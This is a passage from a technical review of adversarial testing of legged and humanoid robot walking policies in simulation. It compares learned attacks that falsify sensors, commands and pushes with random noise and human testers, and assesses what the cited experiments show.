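| Adversary's reward | Training rounds to convergence | Does the robot fall? |
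|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | yes |
| Without tilt and shaking | 650 | yes |
| Without excess torque | 720 | yes |
| Without the survival penalty | 280 | no |
| Reversed walking reward | 320 | no |

Convergence means only that the adversary has stopped improving on its reward. With the reversed walking reward, the adversary converged almost as fast as with the full one, but its attack made the robot follow its speed command poorly and use more torque without making it fall.

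A walking reward includes penalties for missing the commanded speed, using high torques and lifting the feet badly. If the robot walks badly enough, its reward is negative and the adversary gains at every step. A fall ends the run and sets the reward to zero from then on. Suppose the attacked robot's reward is −0.2 per step and γ is again 0.99. The adversary scores 20 by keeping the robot upright and walking badly forever, but only about 8 by toppling it after one second, so the best attack by this measure avoids a fall.

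The opposite holds when the robot's reward stays positive under attack, because a fall then cuts off the reward it would have earned. The theory is still correct, but it describes the attack that reduces the robot's total reward the most. That attack and the one that makes the robot fall are the same only if the reward makes falling the worst possible outcome.

Leaving out the survival penalty probably fails for a similar reason. The adversary then earns reward for shaking and excess torque only while the run continues, so it gains by prolonging the run. Leaving out either of the other two terms still produces falls but takes nearly three times as many rounds, which fits the terms' purpose of guiding the search before the first fall. Shi and colleagues report a single figure for each version, without the spread over repeated runs, so the difference between 650 and 720 is too small to show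 which of the two terms matters more.

### Other ways to fail

Each training run tends to settle on one attack, even if the policy has several weaknesses. Training again from different random initializations may turn up others, but the experimenter can't choose which. Shi and colleagues got more control by changing the weights in the reward. In these runs, the adversary could alter only the command and the estimated orientation.

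| Resulting failure | Tilt weight | Shaking weight | Torque weight | Survival penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Torque over the limit | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The second row keeps only the survival penalty, so the adversary searches for any event that ends the run quickly. It found a way to make the trunk hit a front leg. With a torque weight of 20, a single motor 5 percent over its limit cancels the survival penalty, so exploiting the loophole in the first set of weights becomes the aim. The adversary made the robot land on one foot with its leg in an awkward position, which overloaded the knee motor.

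A robot could pass a test that checks only for falls and still damage its knee. Testing with several rewards reduces this risk, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee finding every weakness.

### An attacker that chooses when to strike

The attack on ANYmal can act at every step. In *Keep on Going*, the retitled 2026 version of their study, Zhang, Cao and colleagues train an attacker that leaves its target, the Unitree G1 humanoid, alone most of the time. They call this attacker the selective attack policy.

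At each step the attacker chooses an error δₛ in what the policy senses, a change δₐ in what the motors do, and a switch b that is either 0 or 1. If π is the walking policy and s the robot's true state, the resulting action is

a = π(s + bδₛ) + bδₐ

When b is 0 the robot runs undisturbed. In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues list what the attacker can change when b is 1:

- It adds errors to the readings from the robot's own body.
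- It multiplies the terrain heights by one factor and adds an offset.
- It adds errors to the policy's output.
- It multiplies the two gains of the joint controllers, kₚ and k_d, and also the joint torques.

This attack falsifies proprioception and exteroception in the same time step, whereas the attack on ANYmal falsifies only one sensor channel. The policy receives 121 terrain heights from a 1-metre square around the robot, each measured from their mean. An adversary can distort the whole map with two numbers by applying the same scaling factor and offset to every point. A factor of 0.5 would make a 16 cm step look 8 cm high. Shi and colleagues left terrain out of their attack partly because they doubted that reinforcement learning is the best way to produce 208 separate errors at every time step. Scaling the map avoids this difficulty, but it can't add a false hole in front of one foot.

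In the second task, the robot imitates whole-body movements such as dances. The policy has no terrain input, and the attacker cannot use those two disturbances.

The switch makes it possible to limit how often the attacker strikes. Zhang and colleagues first cap the sum of all the b values in a run at Nₐ. They then replace this cap by subtracting λb from the attacker's reward at each step. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the smoothness penalty.) The best attacker strikes only when a strike raises its expected later reward by more than λ. The attacker's reward is not discounted, so a late strike reduces it by the same λ as an early one.

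In simulation, the attacker learned to wait, and did not strike (b = 0) while the humanoid walked on flat ground. It struck a few times as the robot prepared to climb a flight of stairs. The share of steps with a strike was higher on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and higher for dancing than for walking. This share fell as the penalty for striking rose from 0.001 to 10.

The attacker's penalty depends on how many steps it disturbs, not how many channels, because a single switch turns on every disturbance. Adding a false terrain map to a strike doesn't increase the penalty, even if an error in the body readings would have been enough. The timing of the strikes therefore shows when the robot is vulnerable, but a strike that changes everything at once doesn't show which combination was necessary.

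Zhang and colleagues score the attacker on whether the robot falls, the squares of its roll and pitch angles, how fast its trunk rotates and the square of its vertical speed. Unlike the reward for ANYmal, this one has no survival penalty and no torque term. The full training objective is V_attacker − V_policy, the attacker's expected total reward minus the walking policy's, so it combines the reversed walking reward with a direct reward for falls. A separate network estimates each value, and a modified form of PPO makes disturbances that raise the difference more likely.

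This attacker also has more information than the one for ANYmal. It receives everything the walking policy does, plus quantities available only in simulation, such as the trunk's true linear velocity. This helps it find weaknesses, but a real intruder would not have these numbers. Zhang and colleagues borrow the Lipschitz penalty from Shi and colleagues to make the disturbances smoother. The switch can still undo part of this smoothing, since turning b from 0 to 1 introduces a full-sized error within one step.

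The attacker disturbs the same quantities, within the same limits, as the random variation that Zhang and colleagues use in ordinary training, so the errors it finds can be compared fairly with random ones.

### Attackers that choose which inputs to disturb

The 341 inputs of the ANYmal policy are unlikely to matter equally, and an attacker can also learn which ones do the most harm when altered. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, AGMR, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*. They are a separate group from those behind the humanoid attack and the state-adversarial theory. They attack a simulated ANYmal running their own policy, whose 34 inputs are the trunk's height, orientation and velocities and the joints' angles and speeds.

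AGMR is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker can read the policy's weights. With the weights it can calculate a gradient, which shows for each input whether raising or lowering it would change the policy's output more. A well-known older attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input by the full limit ε in the direction that the gradient indicates. AGMR keeps those directions but learns how to distribute the sizes:

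error = ε × [βM + (1 − β)(1 − M)] × sign of the gradient

M is a mask that a small network computes from the robot's state. The mask is 1 for inputs the network marks as critical and 0 for the rest. Critical inputs receive an error of βε, and the others receive (1 − β)ε.

At the true state, the policy's output equals the original action, so the difference between them is zero and its gradient gives no direction. AGMR therefore adds a little random noise before calculating the gradient.

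β adjusts automatically during the attack. It is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of the critical inputs' share of the average gradient. Because that share lies between 0 and 1, the printed formula keeps β between 0.5 and 0.73, although Zhang, Duan and colleagues say it approaches 1 when the critical inputs dominate. A critical input can therefore receive at most about 2.7 times the error of any other, which makes the method less selective than its description suggests.

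AGMR uses reinforcement learning to train only the mask, which distributes the errors. The direction of each error comes from the gradient, which reflects only the policy's immediate response. Only the distribution therefore accounts for later effects, whereas the adversary of Shi and colleagues learns both the distribution and the direction.

The same group developed the idea further in a second method, STAR. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example with a four-wheeled robot to show why the distribution of errors across inputs matters. When the attacker spread its errors evenly over all inputs, the robot still reached its goal. When the attacker concentrated the same total budget on what the robot sensed in front of it, the robot ran into hazards and never arrived.

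STAR uses AGMR's mask with β fixed at 0.75, so critical inputs receive three times the error of the others. It also adds a term to the objective that penalizes randomness (entropy) in the attacker's choice of error and the robot's choice of action. This is meant to drive the robot into a wider range of states, including vulnerable ones. The term's weight is only 0.0002. If the mask marked each of 34 inputs independently with 50% probability, its entropy would be about 24 and the penalty would be about 0.005 per step. The robot's reward is about 1 per step, so the term can have only a slight influence unless other attacks are almost equally good.

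The theory behind that term has a more serious problem. Zhang, Duan and colleagues derive one condition that every successful attack must meet and another that guarantees success. Both conditions depend on the sum of the changes in the policy's action probabilities, which is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1 before and after an attack. As printed, the first condition holds for any attack, and the second can hold only where the attack leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged. Evidence for any advantage of STAR has to come from the experiments, in which both methods did more damage to simulated robots than the older gradient attacks.

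AGMR and STAR both use the reversed walking reward, which failed for Shi and colleagues. In both, the robot's reward per step is 0.3 for each metre per second of forward speed, up to 4 m/s, minus a small torque penalty. An undisturbed ANYmal runs at nearly 4 m/s and receives about 1 per step, and its average reward stays positive even under attack. A fall ends the four-second run early and stops that reward, so in this setup the attacker does gain by toppling the robot.

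Neither AGMR nor STAR limits how fast an error may change, and the sign of the gradient can flip from one step to the next. Both also apply a single ε to heights in metres, angles in radians and several kinds of speed. Unlike the adversary of Shi and colleagues, they can falsify joint angles as freely as the trunk's orientation. Their attacks reveal which inputs the policy depends on, including inputs that a real sensor would rarely measure incorrectly.

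## Simulation tests of learned attacks against random noise and human testers

Shi and colleagues also attacked a much simpler policy than the competition one. They used open-source code to train a small "blind" policy for ANYmal, without random pushes during training. It has two hidden layers and no memory, and its input is 48 numbers that cover only the command, the body state and the joint readings. Its simplicity makes it convenient for comparing learned attacks with the random tests that engineers normally run.

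### Random pushes and learned pushes

The simulated robot had to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The adversary received the same 48 numbers as the policy and could only push the trunk horizontally. At every step, it chose a new force of up to 100 newtons along each axis, with sideways pushes to one side only. For a 50 kg robot, 100 newtons is about a fifth of its weight.

Shi and colleagues then ran four standard tests with the same range of forces, three of them based on published push tests.

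| Test | Force on the trunk | When the force changes | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push | random | never | none in 1,000 trials |
| Repeated push | random | every 2 seconds | none in 1,000 trials |
| Repeated maximum push | full strength, random direction | every 2 seconds | none in 1,000 trials |
| Impact | random | one push of 0.2 seconds | none in 1,000 trials |
| Learned adversary | chosen from the robot's state | every step | every trial |

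The disturbances in all five rows use force alone. The experiment therefore supports the claim that disturbances found by search do more harm than random ones, but it does not test whether combined disturbances do more harm than those in a single channel.

The adversary probably gained its advantage by varying the force as the robot stepped, whereas in the equal-strength model a constant push in the right direction would be the worst case. If Shi and colleagues drew the constant forces uniformly from the allowed range, about ten of the 1,000 would have exceeded 90 percent of the maximum on both axes. The robot withstood all of them, and the adversary had hardly any more force available.

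The comparison lacks a random force that changes as quickly as the adversary's. The random forces changed at most once every two seconds, while the adversary could change its force 50 times a second. A faster random force would show how much of the harm comes from rapid change and how much from good timing.

### What no falls in 1,000 trials proves

If the robot falls in a fraction p of random trials, the chance of no falls in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.3 percent, this chance is 5 percent. After 1,000 trials without a fall, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. For n trials without a fall, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million such trials.

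Shi and colleagues don't make clear whether they ran 1,000 trials per test or 1,000 across all four. If each test had only 250 trials, the limit for a single test would be 1.2 percent.

Even 0.3 percent is not especially low for a walking robot. If each trial lasted a plausible 20 seconds, the robot could still fall about once in every two hours of random pushing. The limit also applies only to pushes of the size and rhythm tested, on flat ground at one walking speed. A robot on stairs, or one pushed more often, has a different failure rate.

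The limit also does not rule out a fatal sequence of pushes, because it only caps the share of random draws that end in a fall, and that share can be tiny without being zero. In this experiment, the adversary found a fatal sequence within the same range of forces every time. More random trials would tighten the limit, but no practical number would be enough for coordinated sequences as improbable as those in the noise calculation.

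One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that no push below 100 newtons can topple the robot, because that claim must hold for every sequence of pushes. The adversary's success rate of 100 percent doesn't mean that a robot in the field will fall whenever something pushes it with 100 newtons. Predicting the number of falls per month requires a failure rate under realistic disturbances, which the adversary doesn't provide.

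### A policy trained with random pushes

The blind policy had never been pushed in training, which might have explained its weakness. Shi and colleagues tested this with a similar policy that also received terrain heights. They trained this policy under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, then trained a new adversary with the same maximum force.

Training with random pushes let the robot withstand stronger attacks than a policy trained without them, but the robot still fell.

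These training pushes were not especially mild. With five independent draws per second, the equal-strength model gives about a 2.5 percent chance that one second's pushes along an axis add up to at least half the worst case in a given direction. A simulation of thousands of robots would contain many such seconds. The remaining weakness may arise because the fatal sequences depend on the robot's stride, so strong pushes in a consistent direction are not enough to reproduce them. It may also arise because training maximises an average, in which rare falls count for little. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be right.

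To measure how much the randomization had helped, Shi and colleagues looked for the smallest range of forces that still made the robot fall under each policy. They gave the adversary the permitted range as an extra input and varied it during training, so that one network learned to attack at many strengths. They then narrowed the range step by step until the robot stayed up, and repeated this on several kinds of terrain.

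The policy trained without random pushes fell at the smallest forces. The one trained with random pushes took larger forces to knock over, and a version retrained against the adversary took the largest. The force needed also varied with the terrain, so a threshold measured on flat ground doesn't apply to rough ground.

This kind of measurement can distinguish between two policies that both pass every random test, but each threshold depends on the quality of the adversary. A better attack might succeed with less force, so the measured value is an upper limit on the minimum force needed. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate adversary for each policy, so if one adversary learned badly, its target would look more robust than it is.

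### One hundred human testers

Besides testing with random noise, engineers push robots by hand, give them awkward commands and use their experience to guess what will go wrong. To find out how well people do this, Shi and colleagues organised a contest with 100 volunteers who had a background in robotics.

The volunteers attacked the blind policy from the push experiment, which again walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s in simulation. With joysticks, they could push the trunk with up to 100 newtons on each axis. They could also override the sideways speed command, within 0.5 m/s, and the turning command, within 0.5 rad/s, and could combine pushes and commands freely. After learning the controls, each person had five minutes to make the robot fall.

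Three of the 100 succeeded. Shi and colleagues compared the volunteers with an adversary that they had restricted in two ways. It received no joint readings, because the volunteers saw only what the simulator displayed, and it could change its output only five times a second, because people can't move a joystick much faster.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll rate in the fall |
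|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

At five changes a second, the adversary could choose a force and command only about seven times in 1.38 seconds, so it didn't need the very rapid changes it could make in the push experiment. The falls it caused were also more violent, with a roll rate of 5.04 radians (nearly 290 degrees) per second, almost twice the highest rate that a volunteer produced.

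Access to several modalities was clearly not enough for the volunteers. Together they had more than eight hours, and 97 of them never found a combination that worked, even though the policy had not been trained against pushes. The adversary's advantage came from its training, which is not included in the 1.38 seconds. A network can practice attacks in simulation for as long as the experimenter allows, whereas each volunteer had only five minutes to learn. With a week of practice, they might have done far better. The result is a fair comparison with a short manual test, but less so with testing by an engineer who has worked on the same robot for years.

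The contest also doesn't show that attacks work better when they combine force and commands. Shi and colleagues don't report a group of volunteers who could only push the robot, and their adversary had already toppled this policy with force alone.

### The same many channels, random or learned

The humanoid study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison of random and learned disturbances in many channels at once, because both could change the same inputs and motor settings within the same limits. The robot succeeded if it crossed the terrain or completed the movement without falling.

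| How the policy was trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| With random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |

Training with random disturbances cut the failure rate under such disturbances from 22.7 to 5.6 percent, but made no measurable difference under learned attacks. An engineer who looked only at the random test would see the large improvement but not the remaining weakness. The only policy in this comparison that withstood learned attacks had been trained against them.

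The attacker did this even though it was penalized for each step at which it interfered, so a larger total disturbance probably doesn't explain the gap between 94.4 and 0 percent. The number of channels can't explain it either, because the random disturbances could reach the same channels.

The two conditions still differed. They shared limits on the size of the disturbances, but Zhang and colleagues don't state that the disturbances changed equally fast in both. Simulations often draw a motor's strength once and keep it for the whole run, while the attacker can change it for a single step. The attacker also knows quantities that no sensor on the real robot measures. Zhang and colleagues give one percentage for walking and movement imitation together, without the number of trials, so we can't tell from the table whether one task was more vulnerable than the other. These gaps limit how precisely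 we can interpret the figures, but their effect would have to be very large to explain a fall from 94.4 percent to zero.

### Constant motor errors

In all of these experiments, the attacker could react to the robot. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) removed that ability in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. They altered the joint commands of three simulated robots and kept the error constant throughout each run, like a permanently weak or overactive motor.

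The error multiplies each joint's command by a factor. This factor could range from 0.7 to 1.3 on the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, and from 0.5 to 1.5 on the four-legged Ant. For the random condition, Ayabe and colleagues drew each joint's factor uniformly from the range. For the optimised condition, they used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a set of candidate errors, mixes them to produce new ones and retains the most harmful.

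The tests covered policies trained only on recorded data from expert runs, and versions that then practised in simulation with random motor errors. The scores below are averages over 500 runs, all with standard errors below 2 points. A score of 0 corresponds to random movement and 100 to an expert policy.

| Body | Training | No errors | Random errors | Optimised errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | recorded data only | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 |
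| Hopper | plus random errors | 102.5 | 95.8 | 57.4 |
| HalfCheetah | recorded data only | 96.6 | 75.0 | 12.1 |
| HalfCheetah | plus random errors | 93.7 | 82.7 | 51.7 |
| Ant | recorded data only | 119.9 | 86.6 | −21.0 |
| Ant | plus random errors | 134.2 | 104.6 | 56.2 |

Optimised errors did more harm than random ones in every row. Both kinds of error stayed constant during a run, so timing can't explain it. The extra harm came entirely from which joints the search strengthened, which it weakened and by how much.

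For the policies trained on recorded data, optimised errors lowered Hopper's score by about twice as many points as random errors did. The ratio was 3.9 on HalfCheetah and 4.2 on Ant. The number of motorised joints may explain the difference, since Hopper has three, HalfCheetah six and Ant eight. If the most harmful error needs a particular sign at every joint, a random draw has the right signs, with at least half the maximum size at each joint, once in 64 tries on Hopper, once in 4,096 on HalfCheetah and once in 65,536 on Ant. Random testing would therefore miss more as the number of joints grows. The three ratios are only loosely comparable because the error range on Ant was different.

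Training with random errors also helped against optimised ones, raising Hopper's score from 13.7 to 57.4. Extra training without any errors raised Hopper's score under optimised errors only to 16.7, but it raised HalfCheetah's to 41.0 and Ant's to 32.9, so part of the gain for those two robots came from the extra training itself. Randomization worked better here than in the humanoid study, where it made no difference under attack. A constant error described by three to eight numbers is much easier to cover by random sampling than a sequence that can change at every step.

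These are motor errors rather than sensor errors, and the bodies are simple test models. Still, the comparison is consistent with the results of the sensor attacks on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant in the state-adversarial work, even though the attacker here could not react or change its attack.

### When random noise is enough

Making a robot fall does not always require searching for an attack. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) made their two-legged robot, TopA, fall in simulation by adding only random noise to its speed command. TopA is 70 cm tall and weighs 20 kg.

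Maslennikov and colleagues tested a robot trying to walk forward at 0.5 m/s while noise altered its commanded speed and turning rate. They ran 100 trials at each of four noise levels. The robot's policy succeeded in every trial at the lowest level, 34 percent at the second highest, and 12 percent at the highest. A version trained against an adversary succeeded in 73 percent of trials at the highest level.

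The highest noise level was 0.7 m/s for speed and 2 rad/s for turning. That turning noise is four times the largest turning command that Shi and colleagues allowed their adversary, and the speed noise is larger than TopA's target walking speed. With such a wide range, ordinary random draws are often harmful, so a worst-case search adds much less.

The policy's training may also explain the result. Maslennikov and colleagues had varied friction and mass, added noise to the body and joint readings, and pushed the simulated robot hard enough to change its speed by up to 2.5 m/s. Their list of random variations includes no noise on the command, so the test disturbed a channel that had been free of noise in training. Similarly, random disturbances defeated the humanoid policy trained without them in 22.7 percent of cases. Random testing is good at finding such omissions and takes far fewer resources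 than training an adversary.

The same study shows that even constant pushes can expose failures if the robot is weak enough. Maslennikov and colleagues pushed TopA's trunk with every combination of forward and sideways force from −30 to 30 newtons, in steps of 5, for 10 seconds each. The policy without adversarial training stayed up for an average of 8.48 seconds, so some of these pushes toppled it. Thirty newtons is about 15 percent of TopA's weight. ANYmal's blind policy withstood 100 newtons, a larger share of that robot's weight, in every random trial.

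TopA's results don't contradict the other experiments, because Maslennikov and colleagues don't report how the same policy fares against a learned command attack, which might succeed within a much narrower range. The results do rule out the stronger claim that random noise never finds serious weaknesses.

### Random tests in current use

Fixed and random tests remain in use in 2026. *ADP* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, tests recovery from sudden pushes from the front, the back and both sides. The pushes change the robot's speed by 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in steps of 0.5, giving 28 combinations of size and direction. The strongest 0.2-second impact along one axis in the ANYmal experiment would change the speed of a 50 kg robot by 0.4 m/s. A test like this shows how large a push the robot can take, but it doesn't identify the moment in the stride when a small push would make it fall.

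Yao and colleagues go much further in the number of channels. Their benchmark varies nine groups of conditions:

- friction and motor behaviour
- payload
- pushes and sustained forces
- noise in the body and joint readings
- image noise
- lighting
- surface colours
- the position of the camera
- delays in the camera images

They scale all these disturbances by the same factor and measure how performance changes. The figures below are for their camera-based policy on uneven ground, where stepping on an obstacle also counts as a failure.

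| Size of disturbances | Success | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 28.1% | 11.9% |

Disturbances of half the standard size had no clear effect. The share of falls more than tripled when the disturbances increased from the standard size to 1.5 times that size. Scaling up random noise can therefore show roughly where a policy begins to fail, which a test at one level can't.

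The benchmark's 3.6 percent fall rate was measured without a learned adversary, using standard-size disturbances that occurred independently of what the robot was doing. The humanoid policy trained with random disturbances also failed in only 5.6 percent of such runs, but it failed in every run under the learned attack.

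## Simulation tests of combined attacks against single-channel attacks

Shi and colleagues tested in simulation whether attacking several modalities does more harm than attacking one, using the policy from the underground competition. They trained an adversary for each of the seven ways to choose one or more of three modalities.

| What the adversary may change | Does the robot fall? |
|---|---|
| Command | no |
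| Orientation estimate | no |
| Outside force | no |
| Command and orientation | yes |
| Command and force | yes |
| Orientation and force | yes |
| All three | yes |

Each pair of modalities worked without the third, so none of the three was necessary. The attack that combined commands and forces did not falsify any sensor readings, so the policy received a correct tilt estimate at every step. The robot still fell under ordinary speed commands and forces of up to 15 newtons on its feet.

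The successful attack on all three modalities adds little to the results for pairs, because an adversary who controls all three can also use any attack that worked on two. A failure would have indicated a poor search rather than a robust robot.

Shi and colleagues conclude that "multiple modalities are essential in finding effective and subtle adversaries". They add that the single-channel attacks failed because their ranges were limited. Elsewhere in the study they claim only that multi-modal attacks are stronger than single-modality ones, which is easier to defend. They also argue that well-developed controllers often fail in the real world through a combination of factors, but they give no failure statistics.

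### What the seven outcomes leave open

All seven results are for one policy on one robot. Shi and colleagues don't report the number of adversaries trained for each row, the number of trials, the share of trials that ended in a fall, or the terrain. A "yes" could therefore mean that the robot fell in every trial or only in some, and a single-channel attack that toppled it once in fifty trials might count as a "no".

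Luck in training probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Suppose there was one training run per row and every run had the same chance q of finding a fall. The probability of exactly these outcomes is then q⁴(1 − q)³, which is at most 0.84 percent for any q. The combined attacks were therefore probably easier to find, but a single-channel attack that causes a fall may still exist.

A single failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists for a given row. If training finds an existing attack half the time, five runs would all miss it only about 3 percent of the time, but one run would miss it 50 percent of the time. A single-channel adversary has fewer outputs to learn, which should make its search easier. But its early attacks are also further from making the robot fall, so it may have to learn for longer from the extra rewards alone.

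The later paper *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites the result as a demonstration that attackers can systematically exploit weaknesses tied to the phase of the stride. The seven outcomes can't support that conclusion because they include no measurements of stride phase.

### Addition or interaction

Each combined attack kept the full range of every modality in it, so it had more disturbance available than a single-modality attack. As the theory section showed, the same pattern can then arise if the modalities' effects simply add up, without any interaction between them. The pattern still limits which additive models could explain the results.

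Let c, o and p be the shares of a fall that command, orientation error and force supply at full range, where 1 is just enough to topple the robot. The single-channel failures mean that each share is below 1. The successful pairs mean that

c + o ≥ 1, c + p ≥ 1 and o + p ≥ 1.

At most one of the three shares can be below ½, because two such shares would add up to less than 1. Adding the three inequalities and halving the result gives c + o + p ≥ 1.5.

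If the effects simply add, at least two of the three modalities should each be able to topple the robot on their own when their ranges are doubled. The doubled ranges are 6 degrees of orientation error, speed commands of 1 m/s with turning commands of 1 rad/s, and 30 newtons on each foot. When all three modalities are combined, two-thirds of each original range should be enough (2 degrees, 0.33 m/s with 0.33 rad/s, and 10 newtons). Shi and colleagues report neither test. If thorough searches showed that 6 degrees alone and 30 newtons alone both failed, simple addition could not explain the results.

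The effects of small disturbances can generally be expected to add. *STA* (2026), a study of attacks on driving policies that use both images and numerical measurements, treats the policy as linear close to its current input. Changing modality m by Δzₘ then changes the policy's output by about JₘΔzₘ, where Jₘ is the policy's sensitivity to that modality. If an attacker changes both modalities, the two effects add, though they may partly cancel. In this model, a modality matters more if the policy is more sensitive to it and if its values vary more over time.

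But this approximation covers only one output of the policy, while a fall depends on dozens of consecutive outputs and on where the feet are when each takes effect. It also leaves out force, which acts on the robot's body rather than on the policy's input.

Addition explains all the successful pairs with one assumption. Redundancy between sensors can't explain the attack that combined command and force, because every sensor reading in it was correct. Preparation could explain that attack, but the seven outcomes give no reason to prefer preparation to addition.

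### An experiment that could separate them

Shi and colleagues already had most of the method needed to answer the question. The procedure they used to find the smallest harmful range of pushes could also be used to find the smallest harmful range for every row of the table.

The experimenter would first attack each modality alone, widening the allowed range until the robot falls, to find a threshold for each. In an invented example, the robot falls at 5 degrees of orientation error alone or at 25 newtons of force alone. The next adversary can use both, but only at equal fractions of their thresholds, and the experimenter reduces the fractions until the robot stays up. Because each modality is measured against its own threshold, the experimenter doesn't have to decide how many newtons equal one degree.

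If the two effects simply add, the pair should be just strong enough to cause a fall when the two fractions sum to 1, which here means 2.5 degrees and 12.5 newtons.

| Sum of the fractions when the pair just causes a fall | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| well below 1 | the modalities reinforce each other, or each has diminishing returns |
| about 1 | plain addition |
| between 1 and 2 | each modality helps, but less than addition predicts |
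| 2 | the pair is no better than one modality alone |

A fall at 1.5 degrees and 7.5 newtons would give a sum of 0.6. To rule out diminishing returns, the experimenter would also need to record how far the robot leans under each single attack at several ranges.

Because each threshold depends on the quality of the adversary, every row needs several adversaries with different random starts and the same amount of training. Training five for each of the seven rows makes 35 adversaries. In the comparison of rewards, the full reward converged after 240 training rounds, so 35 adversaries would need about 8,400 rounds. Fu and colleagues used 20,000 rounds to train one humanoid walking policy. The rounds may differ in size, and an adversary that has to handle many ranges may learn more slowly, but the amount of training doesn't look prohibitive.

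Another test takes even less computation and would show whether an attack has to coordinate the modalities. The experimenter could take the command adversary and the orientation adversary that failed separately and run both at once, without further training. If the robot falls, combining the disturbances is enough, even without coordination. If the robot stays up but falls to an adversary trained on both modalities with the same ranges, the difference comes from the coordination that adversary learned. Shi and colleagues report no such test.

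### Turning the robot before toppling it

In the attack on simulated stairs, the adversary turned ANYmal towards the edge of a step before toppling it, which is the best sign that one disturbance can set up another.

Turning the robot first increases this adversary's survival penalty. If the command did the turning, an eighth of a turn at the maximum rate of 0.5 rad/s would take about 1.6 seconds. With γ = 0.99 as an example, the penalty is about 40 points for a fall after 1 second and about 73 for a fall after 2.6 seconds. A well-trained adversary would turn the robot first only if a direct attack from the original heading took even longer or didn't work. The turn therefore probably made the robot easier to topple, and a model that just adds up separate disturbances can't represent that effect.

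The attack may still not have needed two modalities, and Shi and colleagues don't state which ones this adversary could change. The turning command is the most direct way to turn a robot, but forces on the feet can turn it too. An adversary limited to commands might also turn the robot and then topple it with a sudden sidestep command at the edge. Shi and colleagues illustrate only one attack on stairs and one on flat ground, and they don't report how often the robot turned first.

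If the command can steer the robot to a dangerous edge, a command-only attack that fails on flat ground might succeed on stairs. Repeating the seven-way comparison on several terrains would show whether the advantage of combined attacks depends on the terrain.

### The attack on a model predictive controller

Shi and colleagues' successful attack on the Unitree A1's model predictive controller was also combined, since the adversary could change both the command and the orientation estimate. The adversary's reward was the same as for ANYmal. Other researchers had adapted the controller for the A1 from work on the Mini Cheetah, another four-legged robot.

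A false tilt can mislead such a controller through its physics calculations. Suppose it plans an upward force equal to the robot's weight and uses the tilt estimate to work out which way is up. If the estimate is off by 3 degrees, the force points 3 degrees away from vertical and pushes the trunk sideways with about 5 percent of the robot's weight. The weakness therefore isn't necessarily specific to neural networks.

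The experiment shows that combined attacks also succeed against a second controller and a second robot, but not how they compare with single-channel attacks there. Shi and colleagues don't report what happened when an adversary could change only the A1's command or only its orientation estimate.

### More than one false sensor reading

Shi and colleagues falsified only the orientation estimate, not joint readings or terrain heights, so the seven-way comparison includes no attack on two sensor channels at once and can't test the redundancy argument.

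The humanoid study by Zhang and colleagues covers more channels, but neither version trains an attacker that can change only the policy's inputs or only its outputs, so the study doesn't compare the joint attack with its parts. Zhang and colleagues argue for disturbing inputs and outputs together because sensor and motor errors both occur in real robots and compound each other. They do compare a persistent attacker with a selective one, but the two attack the same channels and differ only in how often they do so.

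The attacks didn't need false terrain heights to make the robot fail at imitating whole-body movements. In that task the attacker had no terrain heights to falsify, yet the success rate under attack was 0.0 percent for walking and imitation combined, so the robot must have failed in practically every imitation run. For walking, the figures can't show whether false terrain heights helped, because a success rate can't fall below zero.

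Giving each channel its own switch and penalty would be a small change to the method. The attacker would then learn to use a channel only where the extra harm outweighed the penalty, and the experimenter could count how often it needed several channels in the same step.

### How one wrong reading spreads

Real sensor channels depend on each other, so an error in one can make another wrong without further interference. In *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing*, Fan, Flynn and colleagues (2026) put small infrared sensors in ANYmal's feet to measure the distance to the ground. For comparison, they derived the same distances from a perfect terrain map in simulation. The robot uses its joint angles to calculate where its feet are and so where to look on the map, which means an error in the joint readings can also make the terrain heights wrong.

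Fan and colleagues then added a fixed error to every joint reading. The two versions performed about equally well without the error, but with it, success declined much faster for the version that used the map, because the robot looked up the terrain in the wrong place. On a leg 0.6 metres long, an error of 2 degrees at the hip moves the calculated foot position by about 2 cm, which matters on stepping stones.

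This test comes close to comparing one false channel with two. Both versions used the same policy and had the same joint error, but the version with foot sensors had correct terrain readings and the version with the map had wrong ones. Over 1,000 runs on stepping stones and gaps, success rates were lower when both channels were wrong. Fan and colleagues didn't test false terrain readings with correct joint readings, so we can't tell whether the two errors add or reinforce each other. They also used fixed errors instead of searching for harmful ones.

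Velocity errors can also distort the terrain map. Cameras on the trunk can't see all the ground around the feet, so a mapping program keeps older measurements and shifts them according to the robot's estimated movement. A steady velocity error of 0.1 m/s puts these measurements 10 cm out of place after one second. In the same simulations, random errors in the estimated velocity reduced success considerably more with such a map than with sensors in the feet.

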